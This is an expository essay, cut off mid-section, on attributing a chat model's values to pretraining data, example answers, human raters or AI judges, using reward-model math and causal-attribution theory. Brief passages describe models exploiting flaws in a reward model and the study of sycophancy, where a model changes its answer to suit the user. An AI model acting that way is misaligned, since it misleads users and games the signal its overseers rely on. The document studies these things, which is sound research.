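# Where a trained language model's values come from: separating the influence of pretraining data, AI judges and human raters

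## How a chat model is trained and where values can enter

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer questions and follow instructions in conversation. When people ask chat models about immigration, abortion or climate policy, the answers sometimes lean in one direction. The source of such a lean is hard to find because a chat model learns from several datasets in succession, each supplied by different people, companies and AI systems.

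*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is hard to tell where a model's values come from. In its example, a base model, which has been pretrained on large text collections but not trained as an assistant, takes a neutral position on the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" After tuning, the same model supports immigration. These two responses alone fit several explanations. The model may have picked up the position from the example answers it learned to imitate, from the people who rated its answers during tuning, or from an AI model that rated them instead. The position could also come from the web text used in pretraining, since tuning may only have brought out a lean that was already there.

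### Pretraining

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Over trillions of tokens, whatever is common in the training text becomes more likely to appear in the model's output, including opinions and the usual arguments for them. Most of the people who wrote the text did not have an AI model in mind. The developer's role is to select which text to include, which involves many choices.

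*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents that selection for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The final mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The team cut 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion by filtering and removing duplicates. They then sorted the pages into 24 topics, raised the share of science and software, and used a classifier to pick the best pages, which they repeated up to seven times. The team's examples of good text for the classifier included WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot.

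AI output therefore already influences which human text the model sees. The model also trains on AI output directly in midtraining, a shorter stage of base model training that uses 100 billion tokens. Well over half of the midtraining mix is labeled "synthetic", and most of that is text that other AI models wrote or rewrote. For instance, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and Qwen3, a Chinese model, rewrote mathematical web pages. A base model trained this way does not reflect human opinion alone.

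Commercial developers disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists Common Crawl, pages from the company's own crawler, material from partners, ChatGPT users' conversations, synthetic data from GPT-5.4 and other models, and data created by vendors and experienced professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, has a similar list and also mentions preference data for reinforcement learning. Neither document gives the share of each source.

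### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model continues text rather than answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the textbook version, in which people write the ideal answers. If the answers favour a position on immigration, or decline to take one, the model learns to do the same.

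The Allen Institute does this differently. Many of its prompts come from real users, but other AI models wrote the answers for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, produced a large part of the roughly 2.27 million examples used to train the smaller Think model. Most of the filters the team then applied concern licences, repetition and unfinished reasoning, but with one the developer made an explicit decision about values, removing examples whose reasoning reflects too many "Chinese political values".

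### Preference optimisation with human raters

The next stage, preference optimisation, trains the model on which of several answers is better. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces candidate answers to a prompt, and a rater, a person whose choices serve as the training signal, picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model to many such choices. A reward model gives any answer a single score, r. The usual assumption, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that a rater's choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

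P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A difference of 0 means an even split. A difference of 1 means that raters choose answer 1 about 73% of the time.

Several methods train the model on this signal. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has the model generate answers, scores them with the reward model and makes high-scoring answers more probable in small steps. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) scores a group of answers to the same prompt and makes those above the group's average more probable.

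Raters have less power here than the method's name implies. They can only reward positions that appear in the candidate answers. The developer recruits them and writes their instructions, and the reward model combines their conflicting judgments into a single score. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue that values are actively encoded in the reward model, and they object that developers had rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously.

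The order of the stages also varies. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5 put reinforcement learning before DPO, and one version of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT.

### How AI feedback replaces human ratings

Human ratings are expensive, so in many pipelines an AI model now rates responses instead. This model is called a judge, and its choices or scores are the training signal for another model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes how the substitution works.

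1. The judge receives a prompt with instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text at issue, two candidate answers and a closing line that asks for the preferred one.
2. The researchers read off the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens "1" and "2" as its next output. Rescaled to sum to one, these give a graded label such as 0.6 to 0.4.
3. Because the order of the candidates can bias the judge, the researchers repeat the step with the order reversed and average the two results.
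4. A reward model learns from these labels as it would from human choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

In a shorter variant, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 during training and there is no reward model.

Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained with AI feedback to those from the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with human feedback. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In a separate test, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. These results explain why developers use AI judges, but they aren't evidence that AI judges and human raters pass on the same values, because evaluators can prefer two models' answers equally often even if the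 models express different views on immigration.

If an AI judge is used, its training and the text of its instructions are also possible sources of values. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a long document of principles that it calls a constitution. Claude uses the document to write training answers and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions on those answers and rankings. The January 2026 text, *Claude’s Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), lists several Claude models as authors. A model can also be trained on both human and AI feedback, as Claude Opus 4.5 was, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.5*.

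The team built the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think by taking the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected answer from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model answers better. No human rater or AI judge compared the answers. Any systematic difference in stance between the two Qwen models therefore becomes part of the training signal, even if unintended. Elsewhere in the Olmo 3 family, a GPT model judged additional pairs for the Instruct version, and Qwen3 32B scored open-ended chat answers during reinforcement learning.

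### What a value profile measures

Attribution needs something to attribute. A value profile is the pattern of stances or priorities that a model expresses over a fixed set of value-laden questions. Bhatia and colleagues give a precise version. For a topic T they take a set of questions, sample answers from the model, and estimate for each answer the probability that it supports, is neutral towards or opposes T. The model's value on the topic is the vector of the averages:

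v(T) = (average P(support), average P(neutral), average P(oppose))

The average covers all the model's answers to every question on the topic. Support means support for the topic, not agreement with the question's wording, so a model that rejects closing the gates to immigrants counts as supporting immigration. A move from (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) would be a shift of 0.3 from neutrality to support.

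Bhatia and colleagues use 50 questions on each of 11 topics, with five answers per question. GPT-4o is the grader, meaning that it only measures another model's values and takes no part in training that model. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and found 92% agreement.

The vector describes what a model writes. Bhatia and colleagues treat values as hidden positions that underlie the answers, and stances as the visible sign of those values, but only the stances can be measured. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether AI systems have values in any deeper sense. Researchers can study where a stance came from without settling that dispute, because they can observe a change in the vector either way.

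A model's profile also depends on the setting. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats expressed values as the result of both the dispositions left by training and the context in which the model is used, such as a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Two profiles are comparable only if the questions and the context were the same.

### How the starting model and the feedback combine

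For one common form of preference optimisation there is an exact result about what each side contributes. A model trained only to maximise reward may drift towards odd answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore often subtract a KL penalty, which is a weight β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β holds the model closer to its start. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate the known solution to this problem:

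P_tuned(y | x) = P_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer. P_start is the probability of that answer under the starting model, P_tuned is its probability after ideal training, and r(x, y) is its reward. For each prompt, Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential term as the evidence.

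To compare two answers to the same prompt, divide the formula for one by the formula for the other. Z(x) cancels, and taking logarithms leaves a sum:

log [P_tuned(y₁ | x) / P_tuned(y₂ | x)] = log [P_start(y₁ | x) / P_start(y₂ | x)] + (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β

The tuned model's log-odds are the starting model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. Suppose that y₁ supports immigration, y₂ is neutral, and the starting model gives the neutral answer four times as often. Suppose also that raters choose the supportive answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With β = 1, the odds of support against neutrality rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the neutral answer is still more likely. With β = 0.5 they rise to 1.85, and the supportive answer becomes more likely. With β = 0.1 they reach about 5,500. The raters and the starting model are the same in all three cases,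 and only β, which the developer chooses, differs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty (β = 0), the optimum puts all probability on the answer with the highest reward.

The sum applies to single answers, but a value profile counts groups of answers. Training on feedback multiplies the odds of a supportive answer rather than a neutral one by the ratio of the two groups' average values of exp(r/β). Each average weights answers by how likely the starting model was to give them, so even the feedback's own effect on a profile depends on the starting model.

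Symbols differ between papers, and some are inverted. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) weights the penalty by 1/η, so a larger η means a weaker penalty. Liu and colleagues write the penalty weight as τ in one place and elsewhere use β for a rater's reliability, which multiplies the reward.

The formula has limits as a tool for attribution. The starting model is normally the SFT model, so the first term combines the influence of pretraining and the example answers. Real training also stops short of the optimum. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates the effects of the objective itself from the estimation, approximation and optimisation errors that a trained model adds. Ettinger and colleagues trained their largest Think model with reinforcement learning for 2,300 steps and stopped for lack of computing power while scores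 were still rising. They had also dropped the KL term from that stage, so the formula does not describe that run.

The pretrained model also influences the second term, along with the raters or the judge. Developers commonly build the reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the pretrained model's value biases persist in those scores.

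## What it means to say that a value came from one source

To say that a chat model got a value from its judge is to make a counterfactual claim. It means that if the judge had been different and everything else had stayed the same, the model's value profile would have differed by some amount. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause C in this way, as the difference between two levels of an effect E:

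strength of C = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

C₁ is the actual cause, C₀ is an alternative, and W stands for the background conditions, which must be the same in both terms. For a chat model, E could be the share of answers that support immigration, C the judge, and W the base model, the example answers, the prompts and the penalty weight β. If the model supports immigration in 50% of its answers and would have done so in 30% if trained with another judge, the judge's effect relative to that other judge is 20 percentage points. Researchers can measure this difference directly with a swap experiment, in which they train models that differ in only one source. They need several runs of each kind, because two runs on identical data can give different results by chance.

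*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole training stages. It defines a stage's effect as the difference in behaviour between the real model and a counterfactual model trained without any of that stage's updates, but with the other stages run as usual. Later stages start from different parameters in the two models, so the difference includes the skipped stage's effect on how later training changes the model.

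The size of a cause's effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. Northcott illustrates this with invented figures for a farm where plants average 50 units in height. A small upgrade of the fertiliser adds 3 units and a larger one 7.5, while a partial change of breed adds 2.5 and a complete change 5. Whether fertiliser or breed is the stronger cause depends on which two changes the farmer compares. Sometimes the absence of a cause is not a useful alternative. A model with no pretraining would not produce readable answers, so by that comparison every value comes from pretraining.

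A claim about a judge's influence should therefore name the judge it is being compared with. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) sets conditions for choosing alternatives, including that the choice be plausible in context and not depend on the outcome being studied. A researcher who tried ten replacement judges and reported only the one that changed the model most would break the second condition.

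### Three weaker claims

Observing that a value appeared during a particular training stage does not establish its source. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented words or numbers, and trained them with GRPO on the scores of a judge that they had made to prefer one animal, such as the elephant. They wanted to know whether the model's own preference would move towards that animal. Because preferences can also move for other reasons during such training, for instance as the model learns the required format, they trained a second model from the same initial weights, on the same prompts, under a judge that preferred a different animal, and counted only the difference between the two runs. Comparing one model before and after training would have mixed the judge's effect with the movement that both runs shared, which had a standard deviation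 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of that effect.

Resemblance between a model and its judge also does not show that the model's values came from the judge. The two can agree because they learned from similar text, and the model would then have held the same view under another judge. A judge can also hold a preference without passing it on. In one control, Kim and Choi fine-tuned judges on comparisons that named both animals. These judges kept the intended preference on new comparisons, but their scores for the models' lists reflected it only a quarter to two fifths as strongly as the original judges' scores did. In three settings, the scores still changed the models but did not reproduce the shift towards the judge's animal.

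Finally, a source may predict a value without causing it. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, warn that careless definitions in epidemiology would let someone attribute heart disease to visits to the doctor. Similarly, suppose that developers who use an AI model as a judge also tend to have it write their example answers. Knowing which model was the judge would then help predict a chat model's values even if the judge's ratings had no effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws this distinction for the inputs to a model's prediction. To answer a causal question, one forces an input to take another value; to answer a question about association, one observes the input and updates one's expectation.

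### A worked example with two base models and two judges

Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. One base model favours A by 99 to 1, and the other gives A and B equally often. One judge is indifferent between the answers, and the other scores A lower by 0.5. With β = 0.5, the KL-penalised formula adds −0.5/0.5 = −1 to the log-odds of A under the second judge, which multiplies the odds by about 0.37. The odds fall from 99 to 36.4 for one base model and from 1 to 0.37 for the other. In probabilities:

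| | Indifferent judge | Judge that scores A lower | Effect of changing the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model favours A 99:1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Base model is even, 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.23 |

The second judge lowers the log-odds by the same amount in both rows. Measured in probability, its effect is about 14 times as large on the even model. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one source depends on which others it is combined with.

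The models in the top left and bottom right of the table differ in both base model and judge, and the probability of A is 0.72 lower in the bottom-right model. How much of that drop is due to the judge depends on which we change first. If we change the judge first, it accounts for 0.017 of the drop, or about 2%. If we change the base model first, the judge accounts for the remaining 0.231, or 32%. Nothing in the example makes one order more correct than the other.

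The order does not matter in log-odds. The judge accounts for 1 of the total drop of 5.6, or 18%. This does not settle the question, because a value profile averages probabilities, and users see answers rather than log-odds. The two scales are easy to confuse. Kim and Choi, who measure effects on a logarithmic scale, point out that a result of 0.035 means a difference of about 7% in the relative likelihood of the two animal names, not that a model picks the animal seven percentage points more often. The log-odds also add up only at the ideal optimum, and only if the judge's scores do not change with the base model.

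### Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

The classic argument against dividing an outcome among interacting causes comes from genetics. Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), a reprint of a 1974 article, compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes.

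Some causes make separate contributions that can be compared, as two bricklayers do when they build a wall. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle under both gravity and electricity. Classical physics has a separate law for each force, so we can compare how much each contributes to the particle's acceleration. The contributions of genes and environments usually can't be separated this way, and neither can those of base models and judges if the outcome is a probability.

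Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by estimating what proportion of the differences in height between people goes with differences in their genes, instead of dividing up one person's height. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be common in the population. The worked example has the same problem. Suppose that 90% of chat models start from the 99:1 base model and 10% from the even one, and that each judge trains half of each group. The judge then accounts for about 1% of the variance in the probability of A. If the proportions of the base models are reversed, it accounts for about 25%, although each combination of base model and judge still gives the same result. A survey of existing chat models could therefore find that judges matter little only because most developers had started from similar base models.

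Lewontin wanted researchers to study what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The table of base models and judges above is a small version of this. If the effects of base model and judge are purely additive, the difference between two judges is the same for every base model, and the problem disappears. Lewontin warned against assuming additivity as a first approximation, because such an approximation holds only near the point where it is made. His warning applies to the method that Zhang and colleagues use to avoid retraining, which estimates the effect of a stage as the sum of the first-order effects of its steps. The estimate for removing two stages together is therefore the sum of the estimates for removing each, which leaves out any interaction between them.

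Neven Sesardic disputes Lewontin's conclusion. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, suggests that the two start from different concepts of genetic causation and have different purposes. Northcott shares many of Lewontin's doubts about analysis of variance but thinks that one can apportion responsibility even for an individual plant. In the farm example, a plant of the best breed with the best fertiliser is 85 units tall. The fertiliser contributes 30 of these relative to the average fertiliser, and the breed contributes 5 relative to the normal breed. Other comparisons give other numbers, and Northcott argues that no comparison is canonical.

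This seems the right way to read the worked example too. For a developer who has the 99:1 base model, replacing the indifferent judge with the critical one has a well-defined effect, which is to lower the probability of A by 0.02. It would be a mistake to turn that number into a percentage of the model's values and assign the rest to pretraining. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes the same mistake in epidemiology, where people have taken estimates that the major risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer to imply that known causes do not explain the other 75%. Such fractions need not add up to 100%, and *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that their sum can exceed it.

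### Averaging over combinations

One reply to Lewontin is to average over the possible orders. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this for players who share a payoff. To calculate a player's Shapley value, one takes every order in which the players could join, notes how much the payoff grows when that player joins, and averages these amounts (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020). The players' Shapley values always add up to the total payoff.

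Two sources have only two possible orders, so the judge's average contribution to the drop of 0.72 is (0.017 + 0.231)/2 = 0.124, or 17%. The base model accounts for the other 83%. Ferguson and colleagues use the same kind of average to divide the risk of stroke among ten risk factors. Because ten factors can be ordered in more than three million ways, they recommend averaging over at least 1,000 random orders.

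The average restores a share, but the share has a narrower meaning than it seems to. It is the effect the judge would have on average if a coin toss decided which base model to use. The judge's effect is 0.02 with one base model in the table and 0.23 with the other, so a developer who is thinking of replacing the judge needs the figure for the base model they are using, not the average of 0.124. Kumar and colleagues make the same objection about a model's inputs, where the effect of actually changing one input is only one of the terms in the average.

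The equal weights are also a choice. *Diversity and its causes* similarly asks of Lewontin's argument whether the standard distribution of genotypes and environments should be uniform, set by the researcher's interests or taken from history. For chat models, one could just as well weight base models by how often developers use them, and the judge's share would change.

Shares also depend on how finely one divides the sources. Suppose the critical judge dislikes A only because of its instructions and the AI model that reads them, and neither has any effect without the other. If one counts these as two sources instead of one, their combined share rises from 17% to 22% and the base model's falls from 83% to 78%, even though the training is the same. Kumar and colleagues show that counting a perfect copy of an input as a separate input likewise changes the importance of all the others.

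Perhaps the most serious limitation of Shapley values is that they can assign the same shares in very different situations. If a wall needs both bricks and mortar, the bricklayer and the mortar mixer get half the credit each. Two sources also get half each if either would produce a value alone. In *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, Jansma (2025) proposes a way to distinguish these cases. Causal power is redundant if changing any one of several sources is enough to affect the outcome, synergistic if one has to change them together, and unique if it belongs to one source alone. Shapley values do not separate the three, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if a developer changed one source. They may still be useful where people need an agreed rule for dividing a total, such as a cost.

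### When either source would have been enough

Suppose the pretraining text and the judge both favour A, and either alone would be enough to make the model answer A nearly every time. The base model is again 99:1, and the judge scores A higher by about 2.3, which with β = 0.5 would move an even base model to 99:1. Together, they give A a probability of 0.9999. Replacing the base model with an even one, or the judge with one that scores both answers equally, lowers the probability only to 0.99. Replacing both lowers it to 0.50.

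Each source therefore has an effect of about one percentage point when tested alone, though the two together have an effect of 50 points. A researcher who tested only single swaps would conclude that the value came from somewhere else. The researcher can avoid this mistake by also testing the combination, or by measuring effects in log-odds, where each source contributes 4.6 whether or not the other is present. Using log-odds works only if the formula holds and the researcher can measure very small probabilities accurately.

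Philosophers have long known that a simple counterfactual test fails when two sources would each have been enough to produce a value. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace this yes-or-no test with a degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote has a degree of 1, because changing it alone would change the result. At 11 to 0, five other voters would first have to switch sides, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. Two sources that would each suffice have a degree of 1/2 each. These degrees are not shares of a total, since they can add up to more than 1, and those of the six winning votes in the close election add up to 6.

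In a related case, called preemption, one cause produces the effect, but a backup cause would have produced it if the first had been absent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led David Lewis to revise his counterfactual theory, the best known of its kind, quite radically. In training, a base model may already lean so far towards A that the judge changes almost nothing, even though the same judge would have produced that lean in a neutral model.

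It also matters whether one asks about adding a source or removing it. Jansma's example is an OR gate, a circuit whose output is on if at least one of two inputs is on. If each input is on 10% of the time, 90% of the causal power is redundant, because turning on either input will usually switch the output on. If each is on 90% of the time, 90% of the power is synergistic, because one usually has to turn both off to switch the output off. Similarly, if most of the sources available to developers lean the same way, replacing one of them will rarely remove the lean, although almost any of them could have created it in a neutral model.

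Kumar and colleagues repeat an example from the literature on explanation in which either of two mutations gives a beetle longer wings, but only at certain temperatures. People tend to name the temperature as the explanation because it was necessary and neither mutation was. If a base model and a judge have both learned the same lean from the same web pages, those pages play the same role as the temperature. Changing the pages would remove the lean, but changing only the base model or only the judge would not.

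### Nearest source and original source

A judge's values have sources too. Suppose a judge prefers answers that support immigration because of the text in its own pretraining, and a chat model then learns this preference from the judge. The judge is the nearest source of the chat model's value. The text is the original source, or at least the earliest one the researcher includes, since the people who wrote it got their views from somewhere too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* traces differences between reward models back to the instruction-tuned models they were built on, and from there to the pretrained models.

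A value can be correctly attributed both to the AI judge and to the text the judge was pretrained on, since changing either would have changed the chat model. If the judge fully passes on a preference it learned from that text, changing either one accounts for the whole effect, and adding the two effects would count it twice. Kumar and colleagues discuss a variant of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which causes come before their consequences. If the judge adds nothing of its own, this variant gives all the credit to the pretraining text. They object that the result depends heavily on how much the analyst already knows about the causal order.

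Which source to name depends on what one wants to do. A developer who wants to change the chat model can replace the judge or rewrite its instructions without knowing how the judge got its preference. Someone who wants to know why judges from several companies share a preference has to look at where the judges got it. Naming only the original source can be misleading. In one of Lewontin's examples, a gene affects skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and people who carry the gene earn less. An analysis of variance would show that economic success is heritable but would leave out the discrimination, which is the link a society could change.

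Showing that a value passed from pretraining to a judge and then to a chat model also requires evidence for each step. The particular opinion has to affect how the judge scores the candidate answers, and those scores have to move the chat model in the expected direction. It is not enough to show that pretraining affects the judge's opinions and that judges can affect chat models. In Kim and Choi's control, the fine-tuned judges held the right preference but failed to pass it on in three settings.

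The chat model's pretraining can act through both the starting odds and a reward model built from the same base model. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates a total effect into direct and indirect parts for cases like this. In the worked example, suppose a reward model built from the 99:1 base model scores both options equally, while one built from the even base model scores A lower by 0.5. Replacing the 99:1 base model with the even one lowers the probability of A from 0.99 to 0.50 if the reward model stays the same, and to 0.27 if the reward model is rebuilt from the new base model. The direct effect of pretraining is then 0.49 and the total effect is 0.72, so an experiment on base models has to specify whether the reward model changed with them.

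## Comparing one model before, during and after tuning

The most direct way to look for the origin of a value is to ask successive checkpoints of one model the same questions. If a base model takes no side on immigration and the checkpoint after SFT supports it, the change happened during SFT. Researchers can often use checkpoints that a developer has already saved instead of training their own models.

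For a model that goes through SFT and then preference optimisation, the changes in its value profile v always add up:

v(final) − v(base) = [v(after SFT) − v(base)] + [v(final) − v(after SFT)]

This sum divides the change by date, and it holds whatever caused the change in each stage.

### Earlier comparisons

Many studies of model values look only at finished models. For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions and the values behind them, and gave these to six chat models. GPT-4-turbo's choices favoured truthfulness by 9.4%, while Mixtral-8x7B's went against it by 9.7%. The two models differ in pretraining text, example answers and feedback, so we can't tell from this result which difference is responsible. Mixtral also answered only about 75% of the dilemmas, even when told to pick an action.

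Ethan Perez and colleagues came closer to comparing stages in 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*, they had a language model write large sets of statements that, for example, a liberal or a Buddhist would agree with. They then tested whether models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters agreed with the statements, before and after RLHF. RLHF increased agreement with both liberal and conservative statements, but agreement with the liberal ones rose more, so the models shifted left overall.

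A general tendency to agree would raise agreement with statements of every kind, so only the difference between the two increases points to a political change. The source of that difference is also uncertain. The raters rewarded helpful answers, and the models did not get the usual training against harmful ones. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the models learned to answer as a nice and helpful person would, and that they associated such a person with certain political and religious views. If so, the association came from the pretraining text, and the difference could have appeared even if the raters never preferred liberal answers. Comparing the models before and after RLHF cannot show whether the raters did prefer them.

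### Why base models are hard to survey

The base model is the starting point for these comparisons and the hardest checkpoint to survey. Because it only continues text, researchers often format the question like an exam question, with lettered options and the word "Answer:" at the end. They then measure the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this method on 43 base and tuned models. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a questionnaire of the US Census Bureau about matters such as income, education and health insurance. To find out whether the models responded to the content of the options or only to their labels, they varied the order of the options and calculated, for a question with k options:

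A-bias = P(model picks the option labelled "A") − 1/k

An unbiased model would score 0. Every model had a substantial A-bias, which was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. For example, a base model might pick "A" 80% of the time whatever the options are. If "A" stands for more immigration, the model appears strongly in favour, but swapping the options makes it appear strongly against. Averaging over both orders gives 50% for each option.

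When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over orders in this way, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, regardless of model size. Tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the human answers, was nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions. Opinion surveys showed the same tendency. The OpinionQA study had reported a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after RLHF, and the researchers suggest that this could be an artefact of such biases.

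Random ordering therefore removes one error but makes another easy to commit. A base model's averaged answers may be uniform because the model does not connect the letters with what the options mean, rather than because pretraining gave it no opinions. The same model could still lean one way when it writes an essay.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to suit the user, in 741 checkpoints from 30 models' training histories. They write the assistant's first answer themselves, so the method works even if a base model can't give a sensible one. In one item, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The assistant's first verdict is "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another. The researchers add a reply from the user, then compare the probabilities of the two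 words as the assistant's second verdict. They needed a neutral reply as a control, because one pretraining checkpoint of Olmo 3 abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time even after that reply.

### Forced choice, free text and the grader

Tuned models pose a different problem because they often decline to choose an answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten chat models the Political Compass Test without telling them that they had to choose an option. The test has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. Four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion.

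Most earlier studies had added an instruction that forced a choice. Röttger and colleagues compared forced choices with free text by asking GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write, for instance, a blog post with a clear stance on each statement. On about a third of the statements (19 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. No statement shifted the other way. Small changes in wording also mattered. Asking GPT-3.5 for its opinion of a statement, instead of how it perceived the statement, moved its position on the test by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions.

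*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, citing evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this, since both models stayed in the test's left-libertarian quarter under every wording. Subtracting two checkpoints' scores cancels an error only if it affects both equally, and it often doesn't, because tuning changes how a model responds to the test's format.

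Counting or excluding neutral answers can change the apparent effect of tuning. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses politicians' social media posts to compare the political stances of base models with those of their tuned versions. After tuning, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5 14B. Qwen's overall agreement score fell from 56.5% to 54.2%, but with neutral and unsure answers excluded, it rose from 63.0% to 70.3%.

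A value profile with a separate neutral category helps show whether tuning changed which way a model leans or only how often it takes a side. If the shares of supportive, neutral and opposing answers move from (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) to (0.15, 0.75, 0.10), support has halved. But 60% of the answers that take a side are supportive both before and after, so tuning has made the model take sides less often without changing which way it leans.

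Free-text answers need a grader, and the grader's errors affect the results. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify the answers, and in a sample of 200 it matched human labels for 99% of Mistral's answers and all of GPT-3.5's. Bhatia and colleagues regraded 25,000 answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave the same label as the first grader, GPT-4o, 93% of the time. So a small change in a profile is unlikely to come from the choice between these two graders, although both could make the same mistakes.

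### How example answers changed the profile

*Value Drifts*, the study by Bhatia and colleagues, follows four base models through tuning: two Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The 550 questions come from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o reworded the prompts as questions and discarded those it did not classify as value-laden, so it influenced the choice of questions as well as the grading. For the base models, the researchers added "Response:" after each question.

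They use two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance s on a topic T between two checkpoints:

M = v_after(T)_s − v_before(T)_s

Drift time is the fraction of a stage's training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value in that stage. A magnitude of 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09 means a stance became 38 percentage points more common and nearly all of the change happened in the first 9% of the stage.

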